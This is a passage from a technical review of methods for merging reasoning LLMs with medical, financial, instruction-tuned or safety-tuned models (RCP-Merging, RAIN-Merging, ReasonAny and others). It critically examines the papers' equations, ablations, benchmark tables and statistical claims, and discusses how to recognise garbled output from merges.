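The ablation, in which Yang and colleagues removed one part of the rule at a time, doesn't fit that explanation either. With the sensitivity removed, only a positive penalty would remain, so no change would pass and the average should match the reasoning parent's 73.5%. They report 48.7%. Under the preprint equations, no change would pass with the penalty removed, but the reported average for that case is 41.4%. A signed sensitivity combined with a negative penalty would let changes through in both cases, but that rule also favours changes that harm reasoning. Perhaps the ablation replaced the missing part with something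 that the paper doesn't describe. Only the code that built the merges can show which rule produced the scores, so anyone reimplementing RCP-Merging should work from the linked repository and not from the equations.

Whatever the sign of the penalty, the equations also have the problem that their two terms differ enormously in size, so the penalty would almost never affect the vote. For a weight of 0.5 with gradients of 0.01 on both calibration sets and parents 0.02 apart, the sensitivity is 0.005 and the penalty, after multiplying by 0.3, is 0.000000006. Yang and colleagues found that performance did depend on λ(r), so their code probably rescales one of the terms, although their equations don't.

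The sensitivity also measures the effect of deleting a whole weight, including its pretrained value, whereas the merge only adds or omits the change from fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.47 and thereby reduced the loss. The gradient there is positive, to a first approximation, and so is its product with 0.47, so the vote would reject a helpful change. Multiplying the gradient by the change of −0.03 would give the right sign.

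### What the merged models kept

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues merged Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Medical parent | Reasoning parent | RCP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 51.0 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| MedQA | 53.5 | 30.2 | 54.1 |
| GSM8K | 81.5 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.3 | 76.6 | 71.3 |
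| LiveCodeBench | 2.2 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| ARC-C (school science questions) | 74.9 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| GPQA | 9.6 | 15.2 | 15.7 |

The merged model kept the medical parent's skill. It scored 24 points higher than the reasoning parent on MedQA, which is too large a gap to be chance. Yang and colleagues also claim that it improved on the medical parent, but the evidence is weak. Its lead over that parent is 0.6 points on MedQA and 4.5 points on PubMedQA. All their PubMedQA scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. On a test that size, 4.5 points is nine questions, or less than one standard error if the two models' mistakes are independent.

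Long reasoning did little to improve the MedQA score. The merged model wrote an average of 4,757 tokens per question and was about as accurate as the medical parent, which gave little more than an option letter. Yang and colleagues show one case in which the merged model reasoned correctly through the symptoms of a man who fell ill after a heart procedure, while three other merges got the answer wrong. If many cases had gone this way, the average should have risen by more than half a point.

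The reported average over the eight benchmarks also doesn't match the individual scores. Yang and colleagues give 49.4% and use it to calculate a lead of 9.5 points over the next-best merge, but the eight scores average 51.9%. One score that is 20 points too high would explain the difference. Changing the AIME score from 33.3% to 13.3% would give 49.4%, but so would correcting an error of the same size on any of five other benchmarks. The average could equally come from an earlier run.

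They repeated the experiment with other models and in finance. The domain test is ConvFinQA for finance and PubMedQA for the Llama medical merge.

| Merge | Model | Maths | Code | Domain | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen2.5-7B | Domain parent | 50.2 | 1.2 | 58.7 | 47.9 |
| | Reasoning parent | 86.7 | 76.8 | 36.2 | 76.5 |
| | RCP-Merging | 82.0 | 71.3 | 59.2 | 76.4 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | Domain parent | 39.4 | 37.8 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
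| | Reasoning parent | 68.8 | 89.6 | 51.5 | 84.0 |
| | RCP-Merging | 67.2 | 73.2 | 57.0 | 75.8 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Domain parent | 24.0 | 24.4 | 46.5 | 35.7 |
| | Reasoning parent | 56.7 | 43.3 | 26.5 | 48.8 |
| | RCP-Merging | 54.4 | 38.4 | 46.5 | 51.7 |

Each merge scored within about a point of its domain parent on the domain test and lost a few points in mathematics. The losses in code were larger, reaching 16 points for Llama.

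Some of these results need checking against the original outputs. In the finance comparison, 8 of the 11 merges, including RCP-Merging, have code scores identical to those in the medical comparison, although they contain a different domain model. The abstract reports a 9.2% improvement over rival methods in finance, but the finance table shows a lead of 36.1 points, and 9.2 is the lead in the Llama medical table. The ablation table's caption names Qwen models, but the table's scores for the parent models and the full method are those of the Llama experiment. If the ablation was run on Llama, it supports the method there, but the main Qwen merge has no ablation.

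RCP-Merging also doesn't eliminate garbled text. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 check the main medical merge for nonsensical outputs, it flagged an average of 14.3% across the eight benchmarks, though most of the rival merges did far worse. The rate was zero on PubMedQA and 5.8% on MedQA, so it must have averaged about 18% on the other six. Some of the merged model's long answers may be repetition. On GSM8K, it wrote more than four times as many tokens as the reasoning parent and scored slightly lower. On ARC-C, it scored 16.1 on a measure of varied wording, compared with 57.5 for the reasoning parent, although longer texts tend to score lower on this measure. Yang and colleagues interpret length as a sign of deeper reasoning, but in their comparison the CAT-Merging model wrote almost twice as much as the RCP-Merging model and scored far lower on average.

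### What thirty AIME problems can establish

The AIME result is the main evidence of how much the merge weakened difficult reasoning. The merged model solved 10 of the 30 problems, and the reasoning parent solved 17. If the 30 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for true accuracy is about 19% to 51% for the merged model and 39% to 73% for the parent. The 23-point gap is slightly less than two standard errors, so a real loss is likely, but it could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

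Yang and colleagues report only totals. Results for individual problems would be more informative, because both models answered the same questions. If the merged model's ten successes were all among the parent's 17, it lost seven problems and gained none. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the models were equally good (p = 0.016). If it lost ten and gained three, the same totals would be much weaker evidence of a difference between the models (p = 0.09).

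Random sampling adds more uncertainty, because the reasoning parent's answers were generated at a temperature of 0.6 and so vary between runs. Yang, Si and colleagues measured the same parent at 13 problems rather than 17, which would reduce the gap to three.

AIME is better at showing that long reasoning survived at all. A model that had lost this ability would be unlikely to solve ten of these problems, because the answers are numbers and guessing rarely works. The fall in the LiveCodeBench score from 29.8% to 18.4% suggests that the merge did weaken hard reasoning. A convincing estimate of the loss would need several hundred difficult problems, including some medical ones.

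### How RAIN-Merging protects the thinking format

A different weakness is that reasoning models often solve a problem but ignore instructions about how to present the answer. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) addresses this by adding an instruction-tuned model's weight changes to a reasoning model.

A reasoning model puts special markers before and after its working to separate it from the answer. An instruction-tuned model doesn't use these markers, and merging the two models can disrupt them. When Huang and colleagues merged models with task arithmetic, 6.4% of responses to one benchmark lacked the closing marker. Without it, software can't separate the answer from the working, and a response that should be one sentence long appears to contain thousands of words.

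The first stage of RAIN-Merging removes the part of the change that would affect these markers. Huang and colleagues run 150 reasoning examples through the reasoning model and record what enters each layer at the marker positions. A layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, so adding a change Δ to the weights changes the output by Δh. The method looks for the version of Δ closest to the original that gives Δh = 0 for every recorded input:

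vec(Δ⊥) = [I − Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁺Φ] vec(Δ)

Here vec lists the matrix's entries in one column, and Φ is a matrix built from the recorded inputs so that Φvec(Δ) gives all the output changes. I is the identity matrix, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The expression in brackets projects onto the null space of Φ, the set of changes that don't alter the recorded outputs.

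Suppose a unit has two weights, the one input recorded at a marker is (1, 1), and the proposed change to the weights is (0.20, 0.10). This change would raise the unit's output at the marker by 0.30. The projection subtracts 0.15 from each entry to give (0.05, −0.05), which adds nothing at the marker. But for an ordinary input of (1, 0), the effect of the change falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Protecting the markers can therefore remove some of the added skill. Less is lost in a real layer, where each unit has thousands of weights, provided that the recorded inputs span only a few hundred directions.

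The protection is also approximate, because attention at a marker uses information from earlier tokens, and the projection doesn't keep the model's processing of those tokens fixed. Huang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how much the model's predictions around the markers still shifted. The divergence was 0.0065 for RAIN-Merging and 0.1224 for task arithmetic, and every response included the closing marker.

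### Weighting the changes by attention to instructions

The second stage decides how strongly to add the projected change in each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer. With 365 instruction-following examples, Huang and colleagues measure two averages for each head. Alignment, a, is the attention that instruction-governed parts of the response pay to the instruction. Leakage, u, is the attention that unrelated parts pay to it. The head's coefficient is:

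α = (a − ρu) / (1 + u), limited to a fixed range

The constant ρ sets how much leakage counts against a head. Feed-forward layers get the average coefficient of the heads in their layer. The final sum is:

θ(merged) = θ(reasoning) + λ × α(k) × Δ⊥(k), for each component k

The formula for α is a rough approximation. A small improvement on the starting value, α = 1, would give 1 + (a − ρu)/(1 + u), but the derivation drops the 1 "for simplicity". The limits of the range may therefore influence the coefficients as much as the attention scores do.

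Neither stage computes gradients or updates weights with an optimiser. The merge took 21 minutes for a 7B model, while fine-tuning on the same calibration data took two hours. The table gives average scores in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and several ways of combining them. AIM-TIES is TIES guided by activations.

| Model | Instruction following | Mathematics | GPQA | All reasoning and general tests |
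|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct parent | 52.9 | 47.3 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning parent | 44.1 | 64.8 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned reasoning parent | 45.1 | 62.6 | 41.9 | 49.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 46.0 | 64.2 | 42.9 | 49.6 |
| AIM-TIES | 47.0 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| RAIN-Merging | 48.1 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 55.6 |

RAIN-Merging closed about 45% of the gap in instruction following. Its calibration examples came from IFEval, one of the four instruction benchmarks, which probably inflated its score there, but the merged model also beat the reasoning parent on the other three. Both averages also rose for 1.5B, 14B and 32B Qwen models and for an 8B Llama model. The 32B model had the smallest gain in instruction following, 0.9 points.

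The projection provides most of the protection. Without it, the merge averaged 52.4% on the reasoning and general tests, compared with 54.9% without the attention weighting. Removing the weighting lowered the instruction-following score by 1.5 points, to 46.6%.

Surprisingly, adding an instruction-tuned model improved reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that following instructions more closely improves the chain of thought. Their own evaluation of the written working points at least partly to another explanation, that the merged model may reason no better but be more likely to report the answer it reached. On AIME 2025, a judge model scored the internal coherence of the working at 4.50 out of 5 both before and after merging, but its score for agreement between the working and the final answer rose from 3.60 to 4.10. GPQA showed the same pattern.

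MathIF, a benchmark of mathematics problems with formatting constraints, scores mathematics and formatting separately. Merging hardly changed mathematical accuracy (53.8% before, 54.8% after), but it raised the share of responses that met the constraints from 25.9% to 35.1%. The share that were correct and also met the constraints rose from 12.6% to 20.5%. The Instruct parent scored 19.8% on that joint measure, with weaker mathematics and better formatting, so the merged model's advantage over it is negligible.

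Huang and colleagues didn't merge a medical or financial model. The projection would work without modification on any domain model's weight changes, because it depends only on the reasoning model's markers. The attention weighting would need replacing, since medical knowledge has no instruction for the model to attend to.

### Fine-tuning on plain answers, then merging back

RCP-Merging and RAIN-Merging need a second parent model that already exists. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) describes how to make one from the reasoning model itself. The method suits organisations whose records contain questions with good answers but no written reasoning, as most professional archives do.

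The training step is ordinary fine-tuning on examples that each contain a question, an empty reasoning section and the answer. The model learns the task but may also learn to skip its reasoning. The merge then moves the weights part of the way back to their original values by linear averaging, with α as the fine-tuned model's share.

To choose α, Feng and colleagues give each candidate merge a few hundred questions from the target task and count how many responses contain any reasoning. They pick the largest α at which every response contains reasoning. They don't need to grade the answers, and they need only the first few tokens of each response, because a model that skips its reasoning does so immediately. The reasoning rate falls steadily as α rises, so a binary search finds the threshold in at most eight steps.

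They tested the method on Rust programming and text summarisation, using four open reasoning models. In the table, "other tests" is the average score on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and an instruction-following benchmark.

| Model and task | Target task: original | Fine-tuned | Merged | Other tests: original | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B, Rust | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
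| OpenThinker 7B, summaries | 83.8 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 46.9 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek distillation 7B, Rust | 30.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek distillation 7B, summaries | 78.3 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 51.9 | 46.0 | 49.9 |
| Olmo3 7B, Rust | 46.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Olmo3 7B, summaries | 88.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 61.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Apriel 15B, Rust | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
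| Apriel 15B, summaries | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 58.4 | 43.4 | 57.7 |

All eight final models beat the original on the target task, and most stayed close to it on other tasks. Merging restored most of the performance lost in fine-tuning, including 25 points for OpenThinker after training on summaries. In some cases, merging also removed part of the new skill. For example, the DeepSeek distillation kept only 11 of the 19.5 points it had gained in Rust.

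The selection rule checks only whether the model still reasons, so it can't detect losses elsewhere. Olmo3 always kept reasoning after fine-tuning, so the search chose α = 1, which means no merge. The summarising version lost three points on the other tests.

Forcing the fine-tuned models to write something before answering was also not enough to undo the damage from fine-tuning. In all six cases Feng and colleagues tried, scores on the other tests stayed below the original model's. Stopping the training early worked no better, because five of the six models began to skip their reasoning in the first quarter of training, before they had learned much of the task.

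The choice of merging formula made little difference. For OpenThinker on Rust, linear averaging, SLERP and TIES all raised the target score by 3.2 to 3.9 points without lowering the average on the other tests. The models merged here share a recent ancestor, which is probably why even the simplest formula works.

Fine-tuning and merging together cost at most $9.17 in GPU time per model, of which the merge averaged about 25 cents. Feng and colleagues ran only 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the same tasks, yet it cost an average of $26 for Rust and $47 for summaries. Reinforcement learning preserved the models' other abilities slightly better, but it improved Rust performance less and made the summaries worse, probably because the models graded their own outputs badly.

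A hospital that has already downloaded a medical model can't use it with this method, and would instead have to fine-tune the reasoning model on its own questions and answers. Feng and colleagues did not test the method on medical, legal or financial tasks. They saw no significant improvement in preliminary experiments on mathematical proofs, so plain answers may not be enough when the new task requires better reasoning.

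## ReasonAny: taking reasoning from weights with small gradients

ReasonAny starts from the base model, unlike RCP-Merging and the other methods that protect a complete reasoning model. It adds at most 5% of each parent's weight changes, so at least 90% of the merged model's weights keep their pretrained values. It takes the reasoning parent's changes to the weights with the smallest gradients, which most other methods treat as the least important.

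*ReasonAny*, published in the ACL proceedings in July 2026, justifies this choice by claiming that domain knowledge depends on weights with large gradients and reasoning on weights with small ones.

### How the method selects weights

Each weight i gets a score in each parent, which is the average size of its gradient over a calibration set:

I(i) = average of |∂L(x) / ∂θ(i)| over the examples x

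The merge then has five steps.

1. Subtract the base model from each parent to get the two task vectors.
2. Score every weight in the reasoning parent on 100 mathematics examples with long reasoning, and every weight in the domain parent on 100 examples from its field.
3. Select the 5% of weights with the lowest scores in the reasoning parent and the 5% with the highest scores in the domain parent.
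4. If a weight is in both selections, remove it from both.
5. Add the selected changes to the base model:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ(r) × M(r) ⊙ τ(reasoning) + λ(d) × M(d) ⊙ τ(domain)

M(r) and M(d) are 1 at the selected weights and 0 elsewhere. The recommended value of both merge ratios is 1.

The table shows a worked example with six invented weights. The first four have the same changes as in the earlier example. Here the method selects two weights from each parent instead of 5% of them.

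| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning change | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Reasoning score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Domain change | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Domain score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Merged change | 0 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weights 1 and 2 have the lowest reasoning scores, and weights 1 and 3 have the highest domain scores. Weight 1 is in both selections, so it returns to its base value. This discards both the reasoning change and the domain change, although the paper describes the step as protecting reasoning from domain changes. Little is lost in practice, because only one selected weight in twenty would overlap if the two selections were unrelated. The reasoning parent's two largest changes, at weights 3 and 5, are left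 out of the merge because their gradients are large.

Merging two 7B models this way took 76 seconds and 63.4 GB of memory on one GPU, compared with 33 seconds and 32.5 GB for linear averaging.

### Smaller gradients in reasoning models

*ReasonAny* first compared models by the nuclear norm of each attention layer's gradient matrix. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values and grows with the gradient's overall size. The norms were lower for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models than for the base models in all three families tested (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B). In the Qwen models, the distilled models' norms also varied less from layer to layer. This second result adds little, since the paper's appendix proves that if the norms are small in every layer, they can't differ much between layers.

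This comparison shows that reasoning models have smaller gradients overall, but not which of their weights are responsible for the reasoning. A model that already predicts its text well has small gradients for most of its weights, whatever skill it uses.

### Adding the changes to the base model

The second experiment tests location more directly. The team added parts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's task vector to Qwen2.5-7B, without a domain parent. The table shows the resulting accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

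| Reasoning changes added | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.04 |
| Lowest-scoring 1% | 70.79 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 70.79 |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 83.18 |
| Lowest-scoring 15% | 74.98 |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 68.29 |
| Only the weights ranked between 5% and 10% | 1.36 |
| Only the weights ranked between 10% and 15% | 2.05 |
| All (reasoning parent) | 84.83 |

Adding the highest-scoring 1%, 5% or 10% instead broke the model. The team reports the same contrast for the 14B Qwen and 8B Llama models.

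The lowest-scoring 5% of weights added 0.75 points on GSM8K, which is about ten of its 1,319 questions and less than one standard error. Yang and colleagues measured the same base model at 69.4%, so the baseline varies by almost as much between papers. The evidence that small-gradient weights carry reasoning therefore depends on the jump at 10%.

The failure of the highest-scoring changes is weaker evidence than it seems. The loss is more sensitive to weights with larger gradients, so changing those weights is more likely to break a model, whatever the changes encode. Testing a random 10% of the changes would have been a useful control, but the paper doesn't include one.

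The results for separate bands also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning is stored in particular weights. Merging only the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients did almost nothing, and merging only the next 5% wrecked the model, but merging both raised accuracy by 13 points. Accuracy fell again beyond 10%, and the team concludes that weights with larger gradients interfere with reasoning. But adding all of them produces the reasoning parent, which has the highest score in the table. More likely, the changes depend on one another, so only some partial sets work.

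GSM8K is also the wrong test for long reasoning, since Yang and colleagues' medical parent scored 81.5% on it but solved no AIME problems. A base model could gain 13 points by setting out its working more clearly or by stopping once it has answered. In one of the paper's sample outputs, a DARE merge reaches the right answer, 18, but then invents and answers a second question, and the team marks the response as wrong. The paper does not report AIME scores or answer lengths for the partially changed base models, which would show whether they had started to reason at length.

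### What the medical merge kept

For medicine, the *ReasonAny* team merged Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the pair that Yang and colleagues had used for RCP-Merging. The scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Medical parent | Reasoning parent | ReasonAny |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.4 | 87.2 | 73.8 |
| MATH-500 | 74.0 | 86.2 | 69.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.2 | 30.4 | 11.8 |
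| MMLU | 71.5 | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| GPQA | 40.2 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
| PubMedQA | 51.0 | 38.0 | 49.6 |
| MedQA | 54.5 | 30.2 | 48.0 |
| Average of all eleven benchmarks | 48.7 | 60.5 | 56.0 |

The AIME result is the best evidence that some long reasoning survived the merge. The merged model solved 11 of the 30 problems, compared with 2 for the medical parent and 18 for the reasoning parent. The gain over the medical parent is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

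The merged model lost some medical skill. It scored 6.5 points below its medical parent on MedQA, though it kept about 73% of that parent's lead over the reasoning parent. Its PubMedQA score was almost unchanged, but the calibration examples for medicine came from PubMedQA, so MedQA is the more reliable test. The merged model's average score across all eleven benchmarks was lower than the reasoning parent's.

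ReasonAny had the best average of the seven merging methods compared, and LED-Merging came second with 47.2%. LED-Merging also uses gradients and removes overlaps, but it takes the weights it ranks as most important from both parents. It reportedly scored 72.5% on GSM8K and solved nine AIME problems, which suggests that adding high-gradient reasoning changes doesn't always break a model. However, the paper's sample output from an LED merge is gibberish, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

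### Larger models and other fields

The team also merged finance models and combined reasoning models with safety models, which were fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The merged safety models scored close to the safety models they were made from on most safety tests. The table shows how much mathematical ability each merged model kept.

| Base model and domain | GSM8K: reasoning parent (%) | GSM8K: merged (%) | AIME solved: reasoning parent | AIME solved: merged |
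|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 87.2 | 86.3 | 18 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, finance | 87.2 | 82.0 | 18 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety | 86.4 | 85.4 | 19 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 94.9 | 91.5 | 22 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety, with QwQ-32B-Preview as reasoning parent | 95.4 | 91.1 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 85.1 | 77.8 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 85.1 | 77.8 | 10 | 5 |
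| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 85.1 | 83.3 | 10 | 3 |

These merges kept 91% to 99% of their reasoning parent's GSM8K score but only 30% to 77% of its AIME score. The paper says that the 7B safety merge recovered 98.91% of reasoning capability, but that figure is for GSM8K. On AIME, the same merge kept ten of 18 solved problems.

The 14B and 32B merges kept more of the ability to solve AIME problems than the smaller merges, which suggests that larger models may tolerate the method better. But these larger merges all used a safety-tuned parent, so the method was not tested with a medical or financial parent above 8 billion weights.

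The paper overstates the Llama medical result. It compares a "domain average" of 56.96% for the merge with 34.03% for the medical parent, but those figures are averages across all eleven benchmarks. On the two medical tests alone, the merge averaged 52.6% and the medical parent 57.2%.

### What the ablation shows

In the ablation, the team removed one selection rule at a time from the 7B safety merge. Without reasoning selection, GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.15%, which the team takes as confirmation that reasoning depends on small-gradient weights. But the base model scores 70% with no reasoning changes, so a score near zero suggests broken output rather than just a loss of reasoning.

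It is also unclear whether removing a selection rule meant adding none of that parent's changes or all of them. If none were added, the merge without safety selection would contain only the lowest-scoring 5% of the reasoning changes. That would make it the same model as in the earlier experiment, but it scored 86.13% on GSM8K and the earlier model scored 70.79%. If all the safety parent's changes were added, you would expect the merge to be about as safe as that parent, but its harmfulness score was twice as high.

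The complete merge raises a similar problem. It uses the same 5% of reasoning changes that added less than a point to the base model, yet it scored 86.28% on GSM8K and solved ten AIME problems. The team says removing overlaps makes the method less sensitive to the share of weights selected. In a separate test, this step raised the GSM8K score from 70.79% to 79.45% when they selected 1% of the weights. Removing overlaps only takes changes away, so the gain of almost nine points would have to come from deleting part of an addition that had raised the score by less than one point. The comparison makes more sense if the second model also contained changes from the domain parent, but the paper doesn't say that it did.

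The step didn't help at every setting. With 10% of the weights selected, it lowered the score from 83.18% to 77.78%.

### Repeated and conflicting scores

Some of the published scores must be wrong. The safety and medical merges of Qwen2.5-7B have different domain parents, so their results should differ at least slightly. But the two tables give identical scores, to two decimal places, for linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE on GSM8K, MATH-500, ARC-C and its easier companion ARC-E. ReasonAny's own scores also match on MATH-500, ARC-C and ARC-E, though not on AIME or GSM8K. These nineteen matches are too many to be chance. The medical merge's MATH-500 score of 69.4%, which is below both parents' scores, may belong to the safety merge.

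The scores for the parents have problems too:

- The reasoning parent scores 76.63% on HumanEval in the Qwen safety table and 89.61% in the Qwen medical table. The corresponding Llama tables have nearly the same two values the other way round, so the team may have swapped them.
- The safety parent's scores on GSM8K, HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and ARC-C match those that Yang and colleagues reported for the untouched base model.
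- The finance parent scores 50.35% on ConvFinQA, which again matches Yang and colleagues' base model. They measured the same finance parent at 58.7%. With that figure, ReasonAny's 55.85% would be a small loss, whereas the paper shows a gain.

The ablation table repeats the main table's results for the complete method, except that it gives safety scores of 0.84 and 4.94 on two tests where the main table gives 1.19 and 4.86. The values 0.84 and 4.94 also appear in the Llama safety table, so they may have come from there.

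The ACL version of *ReasonAny* leaves the repeated entries in the two main Qwen tables uncorrected and the ablation scores unchanged from the January 2026 preprint. It adds the experiments on separate bands, overlaps and calibration sets, and a table of computing requirements. That table lists 35 seconds for FuseLLM, which is too short to include the training the method needs. Anyone planning to use ReasonAny should rerun the merge and both parents under the same settings before relying on these comparisons.

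### Two opposite rules for nearly the same measurement

RCP-Merging averages the squared gradients and ReasonAny uses their absolute values, but the two measures should rank most weights in a similar order. RCP-Merging protects the weights that rank highest. In the six-weight example, its penalty would be most likely to allow the domain changes at weights 1 and 2, which is where ReasonAny searches for reasoning.

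*ReasonAny* cites RCP-Merging but doesn't test it. In their respective papers, RCP-Merging scored 54.1% on MedQA and solved 10 AIME problems, while ReasonAny scored 48.0% and solved 11. The MedQA comparison is probably fair, because the medical parent's scores in the two papers are within a point of each other. The GPQA scores aren't comparable, because the same parent scored 9.6% in one paper and 40.2% in the other.

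Both methods could work even if their explanations aren't both true. RCP-Merging keeps every reasoning change, including those at small-gradient weights, so its results don't show that those changes are useless. ReasonAny's results show that some small-gradient changes can be safely added to a base model, but not that reasoning depends on them. The equations in *RCP-Merging* also conflict, so it's uncertain which weights the method protected.

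We can compare the two claims using the approximation behind RCP-Merging's penalty. It estimates the harm from returning a reasoning weight to its base value, based on the weight's Fisher information multiplied by the square of its change. A weight with a hundredth of another's Fisher information must therefore have moved ten times as far to matter as much. Reasoning could sit in small-gradient weights if training moved them a long way, but *ReasonAny* doesn't report how far they moved. The approximation also ignores how weights act in combination, which seems to matter a great deal, judging by the results for separate bands.

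*ReasonAny* reports that replacing the mathematics examples in the calibration set with another mathematics collection barely changed the safety merge's average, from 59.3% to 58.8%. With programming examples, the average was 57.5%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the method finds fundamental reasoning structures. But the same weights might have small gradients on any text, including text that involves no reasoning. Scoring the weights on recipes or weather reports would test this. If the merge worked equally well, the scores would be identifying weights that are safe to change, with no special connection to reasoning.

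### An experiment that could decide between them

The most direct test would remove changes from the reasoning model as well as adding them to the base model. Researchers would rank the reasoning parent's weights by gradient, reset one tenth of them at a time to their base values, and measure what the model loses. They would repeat this with two kinds of random groups, one matched for the number of weights and the other for the sum of the squared changes. Without the second control, a group might seem important only because its weights had changed more.

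DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would be a poor choice for this test because its task vector, measured from Qwen2.5-7B, includes the extra mathematics training that produced Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The test needs a reasoning model fine-tuned directly from a known base model, several hundred problems at AIME level and a token limit high enough for long answers. The test should also measure ordinary text prediction, to distinguish a loss of reasoning from general damage.

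If reasoning is stored in weights with small gradients, resetting the lowest-scoring tenth of weights to their base values should lower accuracy on hard problems more than either control does, while ordinary text prediction stays about the same. If Yang and colleagues are right, resetting the highest-scoring tenth should harm reasoning most. That result would support their account only if reasoning fell further than text prediction, because large gradients may also mark weights that the model needs for all tasks.

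A smaller experiment would change only how ReasonAny selects reasoning weights, taking a random 5% instead of the lowest-scoring ones. The merge takes little more than a minute, so testing would take up nearly all the time. If several random selections did as well as the original on AIME, the method's success would come from changing few weights, and the gradient ranking would be unnecessary.

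## Garbled output: mismatched ancestry and oversized weight changes

Some of the merges that RCP-Merging and ReasonAny outscored lost skills and also produced incoherent, repetitive or empty text, which researchers call output collapse. A user who sees garbled text should first check whether the parent models are compatible, before adjusting the merge ratio as they might for a low score.

### How to recognise output collapse

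The most direct measure is the gibberish rate, the share of responses that a judge considers nonsensical. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found a gibberish rate of 82.3% for a TIES merge of the medical and reasoning models. When asked what was wrong with a patient's kidneys, the merged model produced a numbered list of options that each contained the invented word "Eosinoplus".

The TIES merge's average accuracy was 19.2%, so if every gibberish response had scored zero, the gibberish rate could not have exceeded 80.8%. The reported rate is higher. If both figures cover the same responses, the grader must have given marks to some that GPT-4 classed as gibberish, perhaps because they contained the right option letter.

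Perplexity doesn't need a judge. It measures how badly a model predicts a text of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Low values usually indicate fluent text, but text stuck in a loop also has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. The table compares perplexity with Distinct-N, which measures how much of the text is made up of word sequences that don't repeat. Apart from the gibberish rate, the figures are averages that Yang and colleagues calculated from the models' outputs on eight benchmarks. AIM adjusts a merge using activations.

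| Model | Gibberish rate (%) | Perplexity | Distinct-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmerged | – | 6.9 | 54.8 |
| TIES | 82.3 | 6.2 | 17.5 |
| DARE with TIES and AIM | 79.5 | 31.8 | 80.7 |
| RCP-Merging | 14.3 | 3.2 | 47.0 |

The two collapsed merges failed in different ways. The TIES merge mostly repeated itself, which made its text more predictable than the base model's. Its perplexity was only 1.3 on the medical exam questions, so checking perplexity alone would have missed the failure. The DARE merge with AIM produced varied but unpredictable text, which a check for repetition would have missed.

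A benchmark score of zero is not enough to diagnose collapse either. In *FroM*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) merged an instruction-following Llama 2 model with a coding model. The TIES merge solved none of the programming problems, but on general requests a judge still preferred its answers 46% of the time, so it must have been writing readable text.

### A collapse confined to the 7B Qwen merges

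*ReasonAny* reports perplexity for nine sets of parents. The reasoning parent is a DeepSeek-R1 distillation in every row except the one marked QwQ.

| Merge | Domain parent | Reasoning parent | Linear average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 9.32 | 31.25 | 45.56 | 25.96 | 2,420 | 506,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 9.14 | 31.25 | 43.32 | 25.53 | 3,043 | 750,000 |
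| Qwen2.5-7B, finance | 21.11 | 31.25 | 20.65 | 47.75 | 309 | 108 million |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety | 6.63 | 10.63 | 6.41 | 6.05 | 6.75 | 6.31 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 6.23 | 8.14 | 6.74 | 6.25 | 7.25 | 7.00 |
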